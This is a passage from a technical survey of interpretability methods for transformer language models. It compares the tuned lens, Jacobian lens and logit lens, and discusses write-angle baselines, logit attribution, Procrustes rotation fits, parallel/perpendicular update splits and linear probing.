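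Gupta and colleagues ran two tests for bias in the lens. They compared the average probability of each token under the lens with its average in the final output, and found a close match. This can't settle whether the lens is biased, because a lens that always returned the average distribution would match perfectly. They also retrained a lens for Pythia after cutting the influence of "the" on the loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top guess in early layers, so the training loss probably doesn't overweight frequent tokens. But neither test separates the effect of b_l from that of the state, which would require a control lens that has only b_l. Without that control, the early success on determiners is hard to interpret, since a lens that guesses "the" by default will be right early whenever the answer is "the".

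### Three phases in eight models

But a constant guess can't explain the early hits that Lombardo and colleagues report. They trained tuned lenses on 226 million tokens for eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families and tested them on separate text. The hit rate after layer 1 was about 20 percent (28 to 33 percent in another passage of the paper). Always guessing "the" would score only 4 to 5 percent, the word's share of text by Gupta and colleagues' count. These lenses must therefore be using the state, if only to predict common pairings, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

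Lombardo and colleagues also use the lenses to study where in the stream the predictive information lies. They write the lens's matrix as the identity plus a correction. A singular value decomposition splits this correction into perpendicular input directions, ordered by how strongly the correction acts on each. They call the subspace formed by the top k directions the predictive readout subspace, with k between 5 and 15 percent of the stream's dimensions in the main analysis. They then compare the subspaces of neighbouring layers on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical). The similarity rises through the early layers, stays nearly level and then falls, and the two bends in this curve mark the boundaries between three phases.

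| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of depth | 19.8% | 59.0% | 21.2% |
| Trained lens ranks the final token first | rises from about 20% to 35% of positions | rises to about 56% | keeps rising |
| Logit lens ranks the final token first | about 1% | 3 to 10% | 30 to 50% |
| Predictive subspace | settles | nearly constant | turns toward the unembedding |

The paper's interpretation is that phase 1 adds several candidate tokens to the residual stream, phase 2 raises one above the others, and phase 3 writes that token along its unembedding direction. The cosine between updates and the incoming vector stayed near zero throughout, but it was smallest in phase 2 in seven of the eight models and largest in phase 3 in all eight. In phase 3, the updates also became up to ten times longer and, in seven models, spread over fewer directions. Feed-forward blocks contributed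 more to these updates than attention did.

The trained lens's success, averaged over positions, rises smoothly during phase 2. This may reflect gradual refinement in directions other than the output direction, but the average would rise just as smoothly if the answer became readable all at once at each position, at different layers. Distinguishing these cases requires traces for individual positions. When phase 3 begins, the trained lens still misses the final token at roughly 44 percent of positions. At those positions, the last fifth of the layers does more than rotate an answer already readable by this lens into the output direction.

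The three phases are partly a product of the method, which looks for exactly one boundary in each half of the network, so any curve with a single broad peak will yield three phases. The subspace contains the directions that the lens corrects most, so content that already lies correctly along the output direction may hardly appear in it. The percentages also vary with model depth. For each added layer, phase 2 grew by 0.89 layers in Qwen2.5 and 0.62 in OLMo2, while phase 3 barely grew. According to the paper, its account of what the phases do rests on correlations, and interventions such as patching would be stronger evidence.

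### Answers the model has not reached yet

The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so it can learn any linear relationship between a state and that output, whether or not the later layers use it. A trained lens could therefore predict Model O's answer from *a* alone on unbalanced inputs, before the model has computed it.

Gurnee and colleagues observed such skipping in Claude. The correct answer to a two-step question was "red", and the intermediate step was "Mars". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way through the layers. "Mars" appeared in some layers, but at lower ranks. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars" and then "red".

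Belrose and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They used causal basis extraction to find the directions the tuned lens relied on most, and removing those directions tended to change the model's output too. So the lens and the model use some of the same directions, but the lens could still reach the answer in one step while the model takes ten more layers.

### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens replaces correlation with a derivative. Suppose we change the state at layer l and position t very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of each coordinate of the changed state on each coordinate of a final state. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts, all source positions t and all positions t′ from t onward:

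J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_l h_l))

Setting J_l to the identity gives the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_l is the J-lens vector for one token, a direction at layer l that on average makes the model more likely to output that token at the current position or a later one. Later positions matter because a concept that is active at the current position may not appear in the output until several words later.

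Averaging is needed because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes a general tendency to say a word with the word's particular use in that prompt. When the question is about the colour of Mars, strengthening the "Mars" direction may raise the score of "red". In other prompts it may raise "planet" or "rover". These contexts share a greater tendency to say "Mars", so the average connects the direction to that word.

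The table shows how the lenses differ on the three toy models, giving each lens's reading of the answer's score after layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 for a = b = 1.

| Lens | Model R (refines) | Model D (drifts) | Model O (orthogonal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| Tuned lens | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| J-lens | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |

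In Models R and D, the tuned lens shows the final score after one layer, although three quarters of it has yet to be added. The J-lens shows the running total, even when the total moves to a new axis. In Model O, a small change to the stored fact a changes the final score by 4b times as much. Since b is +1 as often as −1, this effect averages to zero. The J-lens therefore misses a computation whose direction of effect depends on the context, as the other two lenses do. It can also make the same error on unbalanced inputs. If b is +1 nine times in ten, the average effect of a is 3.2, so the J-lens already predicts an answer at layer 1.

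Building the lens takes one forward pass per prompt and one backward pass for each dimension of the stream, but it only has to be done once per model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes that the published code sums over later positions and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, which have unusual statistics. It also describes the J++-lens, a refinement that averages the Jacobian separately over clusters of similar states and then weights the clusters. The weights come from tasks with a known intermediate step, so intermediate steps found with this lens on similar tasks are weaker evidence than those found with the original.

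### What the middle layers of Claude hold

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two and a substantial lead on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was a period or a line break. Removing or swapping J-lens directions also affected the output more than removing or swapping the other lenses' directions.

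The J-lens readings of Sonnet 4.5 fall into three bands, on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 is the last. Up to about layer 38, the readings are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they contain concepts that often match neither the input nor the next token and tend to persist from one position to the next. In the last few layers, they shift to the token the model is about to produce.

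One prompt told the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 in its head. At "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers it showed "edly", the next piece of the word, and none of the arithmetic appeared in the output.

The noise in the early layers may mean that there are no concepts to read yet, or that the averaged Jacobian is a poor approximation so far from the output. An experiment that doesn't depend on the J-lens suggests that the model does change at about layer 38. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with mixtures of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions. In early layers, the state shifted smoothly as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other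 and switched abruptly between them. This supports placing the boundary at about layer 38, but it doesn't rule out readable concepts in earlier layers.

These readings are hard to reconcile with the strong version of refinement, because "nine" is not an approximation of "edly". They also count against the idea that the middle layers are orthogonal to every row of the unembedding. Between about layers 38 and 58, the average cosine between a token's J-lens vector and its logit-lens vector rises from near zero to about 0.7. So later in the middle band, the J-lens vector for "Mars" lies partly along the output direction for "Mars". This is compatible with the orthogonal-computation account, which concerns only the eventual answer's direction. The J-lens readings don't test that account, because they don't measure how much of each update lies along the answer's direction.

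The readings also cover only a small part of the stream. About 25 J-lens vectors were active at a typical position in the middle band. Together they explained at most 10 percent of the variance in the states beyond what the same number of random directions explained. The lens can only identify concepts that have a single-token name, and it doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. Some of its readings made no sense to the researchers.

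### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent replication compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and nearly tied at the other. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, its median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 changed little. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its early median rank from 8,320 to 408, still far behind the logit lens.

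This result agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude, where the J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token. They consider this desirable, because a lens that shows "nine" in the middle of "crookedly" will score badly on that test. The replication didn't include prompts with known intermediate concepts, so it doesn't contradict the main evidence for the J-lens.

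Its second test is harder to dismiss. The J-lens is built from effects on later positions as well as the current one, so one might expect it to predict the tokens one to five positions ahead. It did worse than the logit lens there too, and in GPT-2 medium the gap was larger for the more distant tokens. These results may be due to the models tested, since the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 and even the medium version has only 355 million parameters. It is still unknown whether the J-lens recovers intermediate steps in models this small.

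In the replication, a J-lens with all but the largest 1 percent of its weights set to zero beat the logit lens on average rank at 7 of 11 layers. But it returned only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often right, so a tester should count the distinct tokens a lens returns before trusting its average rank.

Results from newer models are mixed. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's final top token, averaged over layers. In SmolLM3-3B, the J-lens matched at 14 percent of positions and the logit lens at 4 percent. In OLMo3-7B, the figures were 13 and 15 percent. So the J-lens isn't always worse than the logit lens at next-token prediction, but neither did well in these two models.

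### A limit on every fixed direction

Each of the three lenses uses the same map for every text. Gu and colleagues proved that this limits how closely the lenses' directions can follow the model. For a given token and state, they calculate the gradient of the token's score, relative to the average score, through all the remaining layers. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the state would raise that relative score fastest. It differs from context to context because the later layers respond to the context.

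Let g_1, …, g_m be these gradients for one token at m different states, each scaled to length 1, and let r be the lens's fixed direction, also of length 1. The average cosine between r and the gradients is the dot product of r with their mean, so it can't exceed the length of that mean. The squared length of the mean is the average cosine over all pairs of gradients. As m grows, this approaches the gradients' coherence κ, the average cosine between gradients from different texts. So no fixed direction can have an average cosine with the gradients above √κ.

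At the middle layers, the limit was 0.30 in SmolLM3-3B and 0.35 in OLMo3-7B, so even the best fixed direction would typically be about 70 degrees away from the model's own. After layer 16 of OLMo3's 32 layers, the J-lens direction was 77 degrees away on average, and the logit-lens direction was 75 degrees away.

The proof is about directions, and the paper states that it doesn't limit how well a lens's reading can match the final output. A tuned lens could have poorly aligned directions and still predict the output well, though Gu and colleagues did not test one. The J-lens deliberately leaves out the context-specific part, because its average is meant to capture what a direction does in general. As a result, a J-lens vector may be far from the direction that the model reads on a particular prompt.

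The low coherence is also evidence about the two accounts. In Models R and D, the gradient is the same on every input, so the coherence is 1. In Model O after layer 2, the gradient is e1 + 4b·e2 + 4a·e3. The average cosine between the gradients for two independent inputs is 1/33, which limits a fixed lens to 0.17. The measured limits of 0.30 and 0.35 are much closer to this value than to the limit of 1 for a drift that turns every text's content in the same way. This evidence is only suggestive, because ordinary changes in attention and in the feed-forward blocks would also make the gradients vary, whether or not those changes help to compute the answer.

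As an alternative, Gu and colleagues pass each state through the model's remaining layers while withholding part of the context. In their LexFrame[1] version, the state can attend to earlier positions, but those positions can't exchange information with each other above the state's layer. At the middle layers, LexFrame's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the model's own. Averaged over layers, its top token matched the model's final top token at 86 percent of positions.

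That accuracy makes the procedure unsuitable for finding the layer at which the model computes the answer. Applied to Model O before layer 1, it would fetch a and b, multiply them and return the correct score, even though the model had not yet done anything. The objection to the tuned lens applies more strongly here, because this procedure runs the model's actual remaining computation.

A stricter version, LexFrame[0], passes the state through the remaining layers but replaces their attention with a typical output, so the state gains no new information from other positions. It still matched the final token at 64 percent of positions, averaged over layers, in both models. Much of the prediction therefore depends on information that the state already holds but the J-lens and the logit lens can't read. The later layers could be computing the answer from this information or just rotating it in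 a way that depends on the context. A tuned lens trained on the same two models would show how much of it a single linear map can recover.

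## Measuring the direction in which each layer writes

A lens decodes the state of the residual stream, which combines the updates from every layer so far. Measuring one layer's update directly shows what that layer contributed. The two accounts differ on how much of each update before the last layers lies along the output direction. But a small share is hard to interpret, because even random vectors in a space this large are nearly orthogonal.

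### What chance predicts

The angle θ between an update u and the output direction w comes from their cosine:

cos θ = (u · w) / (|u| |w|)

The squared cosine is the share of the update's squared length that lies along w. If u is independent of w and equally likely to point in any direction in d dimensions, the average squared cosine is 1/d. With w as the first axis and u scaled to length 1, the squares of u's coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine is the first coordinate, so it averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d.

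| Width of the stream | Standard deviation of the cosine | Same, as degrees from 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 2.1 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.9 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.6 |

A single update at 88 degrees to the answer's direction could easily arise by chance at width 768, but at width 8,192 that angle is about three standard deviations from 90 degrees.

This baseline needs adjusting for real models because published angles are usually averages over many positions, and averaging shrinks chance deviations. For random vectors of width 768, the average angle over 10,000 independent positions should fall within about 0.04 degrees of 90. An average of 85 degrees is therefore a real departure from orthogonality, even though it can still be described as "near-orthogonal".

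Real vectors also don't spread evenly over all the directions. The participation ratio measures how widely they spread. If λ_1, λ_2, … are the variances of a set of vectors along their principal axes, then

PR = (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

Ten equal variances give a participation ratio (PR) of 10. One direction with variance 1,000 and 700 directions with variance 1 give 2.9, so a low ratio doesn't mean the other directions have no variance. The ratio also sets a chance baseline for the cosine between two vectors. If the vectors are unrelated and come from the same distribution, centred on zero, the standard deviation of their cosine is roughly 1/√PR. For a ratio of 10, that is 0.32, or about 18 degrees either side of 90.

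Finally, a model's output favours frequent tokens at almost every position, so a layer that always promotes "the" will align partly with the output direction without contributing anything to the particular answer. A good control is to pair each update with the output direction from a different, randomly chosen position. Only the difference in alignment between the real and shuffled pairs is specific to the answer.

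### Write angles in a 12-layer model

Oskin made the most detailed measurements of this kind, using nine training runs of a small model that differed only in random seed. The model has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 125 million parameters, and each run made one pass over about 8.9 billion tokens of web text. Five runs produced a usable model, with an average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 19.2. The results below exclude the other four, whose perplexities were between 21.6 and 39.5. Oskin also screened runs by the participation ratio of their final states, so the selection depended partly on the geometry under study. All four failed runs, but none of the usable ones, had writes more than 100 degrees from the output.

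Oskin passes each write through the final normalization and the unembedding, which gives one score per vocabulary token, and reports the angle between these scores and the model's final logits. This compares the write with the whole prediction rather than with a single token's unembedding row. In the table, the last column is the squared cosine of the average angle, and the layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

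| Writes | Average angle to the final logits | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 1 to 7 | 84.9° | 0.008 |
| Feed-forward, layers 1 to 7 | 84.5° | 0.009 |
| Attention, late layers | about 82° | 0.02 |
| Feed-forward, late layers | about 64° | 0.19 |
| Feed-forward, last layer | about 55° | 0.33 |

Attention's average angle stayed between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. This fits the logit lens result, in which the final token settled late, at layer 9.2 on average. It settled in layers 8 to 11 at 84 percent of positions, and not until layer 11, the last layer, at 39 percent of all positions.

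The feed-forward writes turn far too much in the late layers for chance to explain, but the early angles are harder to judge. The early tilt of 5 degrees, averaged over many positions, is more than random vectors in 768 dimensions would show, so these writes seem to lean slightly toward the prediction. However, the unembedding stretches some directions more than others, which makes chance cosines larger between lists of scores than between vectors in the stream. Frequent tokens could also produce the tilt. Oskin warns that angles near 90 degrees are easy to over-interpret, but the paper's three matched controls are for other measurements. A shuffled control would show how much of the 5 degrees is specific to the answer.

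The angle also depends on whether the tester first centres the logits by subtracting their average. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with final logits of 12, 10 and 8, centring changes them to 2, 0 and −2.

| Scores from one write | Effect on the prediction | Uncentred angle | Centred angle |
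|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | strengthens it | 81° | 0° |
| 0, 1, 2 | weakens it | 49° | 180° |

Without centring, the write that only strengthens the prediction looks nearly orthogonal to it, and less aligned with it than the write that opposes the prediction. Oskin centres the logits in a training penalty later in the paper, but the definition of the write angle doesn't mention centring. If the reported angles are uncentred, some early writes could be better or worse aligned with the prediction than they appear.

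### Adding up small contributions

Even if every layer's writes were correctly measured at 85 degrees from the answer, their sum could still turn steadily toward it, as the refinement account describes. A 12-layer model makes 24 writes, two per layer. Suppose each has length 1 and lies 85 degrees from the answer, and the parts orthogonal to the answer point in unrelated directions. The parts along the answer all have the same sign, so they add up to 24 × 0.087 = 2.1. The orthogonal parts partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number, to about 4.9. The total is then 67 degrees from the answer. With 160 writes, as in an 80-layer model, it is 42 degrees away.

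Direct logit attribution tests whether this happens. The final normalization divides the last state by a number s that measures its size. If the tester computes s once, from the actual final state, and then holds it fixed, the logit of token t splits exactly into one term per update:

logit of t = (w_t · h_0)/s + (w_t · u_1)/s + … + (w_t · u_L)/s

Here w_t is the token's unembedding row, multiplied elementwise by the normalization's gains. If the normalization subtracts the average coordinate, the tester also subtracts each update's average coordinate from that update. The tester can split each u further into an attention part and a feed-forward part. Unlike the angle, attribution depends on the update's length. A late update of length 10 at 55 degrees to the output direction adds 5.7 along that direction, while an early update of length 2 at 85 degrees adds 0.17.

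In Oskin's models, the last few feed-forward blocks contributed almost all of the answer's logit, and the last one alone supplied about a third. Attention and the token embedding contributed essentially nothing. The contributions along the answer had the same sign, so they added up, and they grew with depth. For these models, the concentration in the last blocks is better evidence against steady refinement than the angles are, because it rules out an answer built from many small early contributions.

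Attribution measures only the direct effect of an update on the logits. In Model O, the toy network that stores two facts and multiplies them in its last layer, the first two layers get no credit, although the answer depends on both. Attention's near-zero score in Oskin's models is limited in the same way. An attention block may fetch a fact that a later feed-forward block turns into the answer, but only the feed-forward block gets credit. Attribution also can't distinguish Model O from Model D, the drifting model, because both write the whole answer onto the output direction in layer 4.

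The choice of direction matters here too. If a late layer favours "Paris" only by lowering the logit of "Rome", its effect shows up when the tester attributes the difference between the two logits, but not the logit of "Paris" alone.

### Orthogonal to the answer is still visible

A write at nearly 90 degrees to the final prediction has little overall alignment with it, but may still change the scores of many other tokens. The angle therefore doesn't establish that these writes lie in a subspace that the unembedding discards, as Oskin describes them.

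To have no direct effect on the logits, a write must be orthogonal to every row of the unembedding. These models have far more rows than dimensions, so normally no direction is orthogonal to all of them. The one exception is a write that adds the same amount to every coordinate, which the normalization in Oskin's models removes before the unembedding by subtracting the average coordinate. Writes in any other direction affect the logits, though some may do so very weakly.

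A tester can measure how weakly. Multiply the update by the unembedding matrix W, centre the resulting scores, and divide their length by the length of the update:

visibility of u = |centred W u| / |u|

The same ratio for random vectors gives a baseline. An update whose visibility is near this baseline and whose angle to the answer is 90 degrees promotes or suppresses other tokens. An update whose visibility is far below the baseline does something that doesn't show in the output yet. Only the second case supports the claim that the middle layers work in directions that have little direct effect on the logits.

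Oskin's own attribution results suggest that much of the off-answer content is visible. The parts of the writes orthogonal to the answer promote other tokens, a different set for each write. These parts build up through the network and largely cancel at the final write, where their sum is 0.18 times as long as it would be if their directions were unrelated. In the example with 24 writes, such cancellation would reduce the orthogonal total from 4.9 to about 0.9 and leave the final state 23 degrees from the answer instead of 67.

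Unrelated vectors wouldn't cancel so thoroughly, so some writes must be removing what others added. This resembles the correction in the refinement account's "strengthen and correct", although here it happens mainly at the end. It also makes it harder to divide layers simply into those that compute and those that write the answer, because the final write both adds to the answer and removes competing answers.

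### Was the earlier state turned, or did something new arrive?

The logit lens gives identical readings for Model D and Model O. To look for the difference between them, we can compare the geometry of their states with a Procrustes fit.

The rows of a matrix X are the states at an earlier layer, and the rows of Y are the states at a later layer for the same positions. After centring both matrices, we find the rotation R (reflections are also allowed) that brings XR as close as possible to Y. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the best R is UVᵀ. The fit needs many more positions than the stream has dimensions. With a single position, some rotation always turns the earlier vector to point exactly along the later one.

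Two numbers summarize the result. One is the share of the change between X and Y that the rotation explains. Oskin gives no explicit formula for it, but a literal reading is

1 − |XR − Y|² / |X − Y|²

The other measure is the share of Y orthogonal to the rotated earlier states, which Oskin calls new content. The table shows both measures for the step from layer 3 to layer 4 in the toy models, over all four input pairs, along with direct logit attribution.

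| Measurement | Model R (refines) | Model D (drifts) | Model O (orthogonal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to layers 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| Change explained by a rotation | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| New content in the final state | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |

So the fit separates drift from orthogonal computation, which attribution and the logit lens can't do.

Across layers 8 to 11 of Oskin's models, the best rotation explained 0.38 of the change, and 64 percent of the final state was new content. As a check, Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers, and the fit recovered it with a score of 1.00. The results were similar early in the network, from layer 1 to layer 6, where a rotation explained 0.33 of the change and 81 percent of the state was new. Oskin also fitted a separate rotation for each of 44 common token types, to see whether a clean rotation existed for some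 of them. The best candidates were function words and punctuation, but a rotation explained only 0.20 of their change on average, and 0.50 in the best single case.

This is good evidence against the idea that the answer is already complete in another direction and a late layer only rotates it into the output direction. It is weaker evidence that the late layers computed something new, because a rotation can't stretch one direction more than another. Suppose an earlier state holds the answer at strength 1 on e1, the output direction, and an unrelated fact at strength 1 on e2. Later layers only strengthen the answer, raising it to 4. The best-fitting rotation is then no rotation at all, which explains none of the change, and the new-content measure is 26 percent. A low rotation score with substantial "new content" is therefore compatible with both refinement and orthogonal computation.

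The 64 percent should also be compared with the share expected by chance. The length of the state grew by a factor of 1.74 over the same layers, so if the later layers had added vectors unrelated to the earlier state, the new share would be 1 − 1/1.74², or 67 percent. The measured share is close to what such unrelated additions would produce, whether or not they had anything to do with the answer. In the early layers, the length grew by a factor of 1.59, and the same calculation gives 60 percent. The measured share there is 81 percent, which suggests that the early layers also erase some of the earlier state.

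A better comparison would fit both the rotation and an unrestricted linear map from X to Y. The unrestricted map can stretch as well as rotate, so whatever it fails to predict wasn't linearly available in the earlier state. A tester should still separately measure how well it predicts the part of Y along the output direction, because that part is small and the map can fit it badly while fitting the whole state well.

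Oskin did find a regular rotation in a set of concept directions, which turned together by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. A single rotation, fitted to about 250,000 ordinary token states and not to the concepts, predicted the concepts' new positions with an R² of 0.93. Assuming that they didn't move gave an R² of 0.76. The rotation stayed within directions nearly orthogonal to the output. The intermediate content of these models therefore undergoes representational drift, while the answer seems to arrive mostly by addition. A lens that ignores the drift will give wrong readings of the middle layers, but correcting for it won't necessarily reveal an early answer.

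The turning may not serve any purpose. If a layer's update is approximated as a matrix A times the incoming state, the turning comes from the antisymmetric part of A. That part's share was between 0.675 and 0.687 in the trained models, close to the 0.706 of a random matrix, which has no particular tendency to turn or stretch the state.

### Parallel and perpendicular to the incoming state

Other measurements compare the update with the state it is added to. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split each update u into a part parallel to the incoming state h and a part perpendicular to it:

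α = (u · h) / |h|²

u_parallel = α h

u_perpendicular = u − α h

The new state is then (1 + α)h + u_perpendicular. The parallel part only changes the length of h. The next block normalizes the state before reading it, so a change in length alone doesn't affect that block, but it does affect how much later updates change the state's direction. If α is 0.25, for example, h becomes a quarter longer, and the same later update changes the direction correspondingly less.

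In the attention blocks of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, removing the parallel part changed the output by 25 percent of its length on average, and the parallel part accounted for 9 percent of the squared length. In a stream of about a thousand dimensions, a random update would have about 0.1 percent of its squared length in the parallel part. He and colleagues therefore call the parallel part substantial, while Lombardo and colleagues describe updates in other models as approximately orthogonal to the incoming state. The two descriptions differ less than their wording suggests, because a cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees, is far from chance but still leaves most of the update perpendicular.

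He and colleagues then removed each part to test how much the model's performance depends on it. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the perpendicular part of the attention updates raised perplexity by tens of thousands, while removing the parallel part lowered the average score on seven benchmarks only from 61.6 to 59.2 percent. In the feed-forward blocks of the 0.6B model, removing the perpendicular part raised the loss by 16, and removing the parallel part raised it by 0.12.

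Removing each part completely is an unequal comparison because the perpendicular part is so much larger. Partial edits are fairer, and they also showed that the model was much more sensitive to scaling the perpendicular part. Perplexity rose steeply when that part was scaled even slightly up or down. The size of an edit doesn't fully explain the damage, though. He and colleagues made a similar edit inside the attention block, before its output projection. From the information arriving from other positions, they removed the component along the current token's own value vector, which is what that token contributes to attention. In the 0.6B model, this changed the block's output by 49 percent of its length, about twice as much as the edit in the residual stream. Yet in the 1.7B model it lowered benchmark scores by only 1.5 points, less than the residual-stream edit did.

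In models trained from scratch, removing the part of every attention update parallel to the incoming state raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.3 points at 1.4 billion parameters and 0.7 points at 2.7 billion. Attention apparently doesn't need to reinforce the direction of the incoming state for a model to learn well.

These results don't establish the orthogonal-computation account, because the part that proved essential is perpendicular to the incoming state and not necessarily to the output direction. Model O's last update, for example, is perpendicular to the incoming state even though all of it is the answer. To decide between the accounts, a tester has to split the perpendicular part again, into a component along the output direction and a remainder, and remove each one separately.

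### The predicted token and the main axes of variation

The measurements so far follow one model through its layers. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, instead compares the states that different prompts produce at the same layer. The study covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and divides each state into four mutually orthogonal parts:

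- **P** is the component along the unembedding row of the token that the model finally predicts. The same row serves at every layer.
- **D** contains the directions along which the remaining states differ most from prompt to prompt.
- **S** contains the directions with the next most variation.
- **F** is everything else, which is more than 99 percent of the dimensions in nearly all the models.

Guda calls P, D and S together the "prediction interface" and describes D and S as close to the prediction. "Close" refers to the order in which the procedure extracts them. D, S and F are all orthogonal to P by construction, so D is no closer to the output direction in angle than F is.

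The main geometric finding is that the predicted token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation, averaged over depth in the ten instruction-tuned models. Guda interprets this as protecting the prediction from the large variation elsewhere in the stream. The angle expected by chance depends on the number of axes. A random direction in d dimensions has an average squared cosine of k/d with a subspace of k axes. At width 4,096, a random direction is typically 89 degrees from a single axis, 88 from a subspace of 4, 87 from 12 and 84 from 50. The reported angles are therefore about what chance would give for a few dozen axes and smaller than chance for only a few, so they don't show that the models keep the predicted token's direction unusually far from the main variation.

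At the last layer, however, the angle fell to about 73 degrees on a set of 224 short questions with one-token answers. At width 4,096, a random direction would come that close only to a subspace of about 350 dimensions, and 224 prompts can vary along at most 223. So at the end of the network, prompts differ along the direction of the predicted token. Both accounts predict this, since in both the answer lies on the output direction by then.

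On the short questions, D had a participation ratio of about 4 and S about 10.5 across the ten instruction-tuned models, whose widths run from 2,880 to 8,192. Neither ratio correlated significantly with width. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama both had a ratio of 4.0 for D, although the larger one is twice as wide. Guda concludes that wider models keep a narrow interface to the output and add room for computation around it. But the participation ratio of F, which lay between 33 and 65, didn't grow with width either, so the wider models didn't use more dimensions on these prompts, although they had more available.

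The choice of prompts may determine these numbers. The 224 prompts are 14 questions, each worded 16 ways, and the differences between 14 group averages can span at most 13 dimensions, however wide the model is. On 96 more varied story openings, the ratio for D rose to 13.6 on average. When Guda later increased the number of genuinely different items while keeping the number of prompts fixed, the dimensionality rose substantially. Adding clutter or changing the wording barely affected it.

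The increase from D to S to F also needs careful interpretation, because removing the largest variances usually leaves a flatter set. If the variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the participation ratio is 2.5 for the whole set and about 11 after the three largest are removed. A smooth spectrum with no special relation to the output would show the same pattern.

Some of Guda's results depend on more than variance. Guda measured how tightly the states cluster locally by comparing each state's distance to its near neighbours with the average distance between all states. The clustering was strongest in D and weakest in F. When Guda repeated the measurement with parts ordered by variance alone, without first removing P, the contrast was smaller in all 30 combinations of model and prompt set. The variance-only version produced 80 percent of the original contrast on the short questions,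 but only 46 percent on a mixture of stories, code, mathematics and several languages.

This suggests that anchoring the analysis to the predicted token reveals some structure that variance alone misses. The difference may not be due to the predicted token, though, because the two procedures also construct their parts differently. Repeating the analysis with another token's unembedding row, or a random direction, in place of P for each prompt would test this directly. Guda says this comparison would settle the matter, but did not run it.

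Guda also points out that a large component along a token's unembedding row doesn't guarantee that the model will predict that token, because another token may have a higher logit. If "Paris" has a logit of 9 and "Rome" has 10, the model predicts "Rome", however well the state aligns with "Paris". The four-part division puts the predicted token's row in P, while the parts of competing tokens' rows that are orthogonal to it are spread over D, S and F. Guda therefore describes F as weakly read by the unembedding, not unread, and hasn't established whether D and S contain the directions of the runner-up tokens. If they do, some of the variation that looks like computation away from the output would be competition between possible answers.

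## Probing for information the output does not show

The write angle measures how closely a layer's update aligns with the answer's direction, but not what the update contains. An update at 90 degrees to that direction might hold an intermediate result, a copy of the current token or nothing the model needs. To find out, researchers train a linear probe, a regression or classifier that predicts a chosen property of the input from a layer's vectors. If the probe still succeeds after they remove the output directions from those vectors, the layer holds information that refinement of the output direction doesn't explain.

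### Training a probe

The tester runs the model on many inputs with a known property y, such as the number of open brackets, and records the state h at one layer and position. For a numerical property, the probe consists of a direction v and a constant c that minimize

sum over inputs of (v · h + c − y)² + λ|v|²

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. For a property with categories, logistic regression fits one direction per category. The model itself stays fixed. The tuned lens is also a kind of probe, with the model's own final prediction as its target.

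A probe's accuracy on its training inputs proves little, because with 4,096 coordinates a linear classifier can normally fit any two-way labelling of 4,000 vectors, even a random one. Probes should therefore be scored on held-out inputs, and near-duplicates should not be divided between the training and held-out sets. For example, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asks a model both whether c causes e and whether e causes c, and keeps the two questions in the same fold.

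A second check is to train the probe on random labels. *Causal Tongue-Tie* does this by shuffling the labels, a control it credits to Hewitt and Liang (2019). This probe should score at chance on held-out inputs, and a higher score suggests a leak between the training and held-out sets. A stricter control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing words, so the tester measures how far the probe's score on the real task exceeds its score on the control task.

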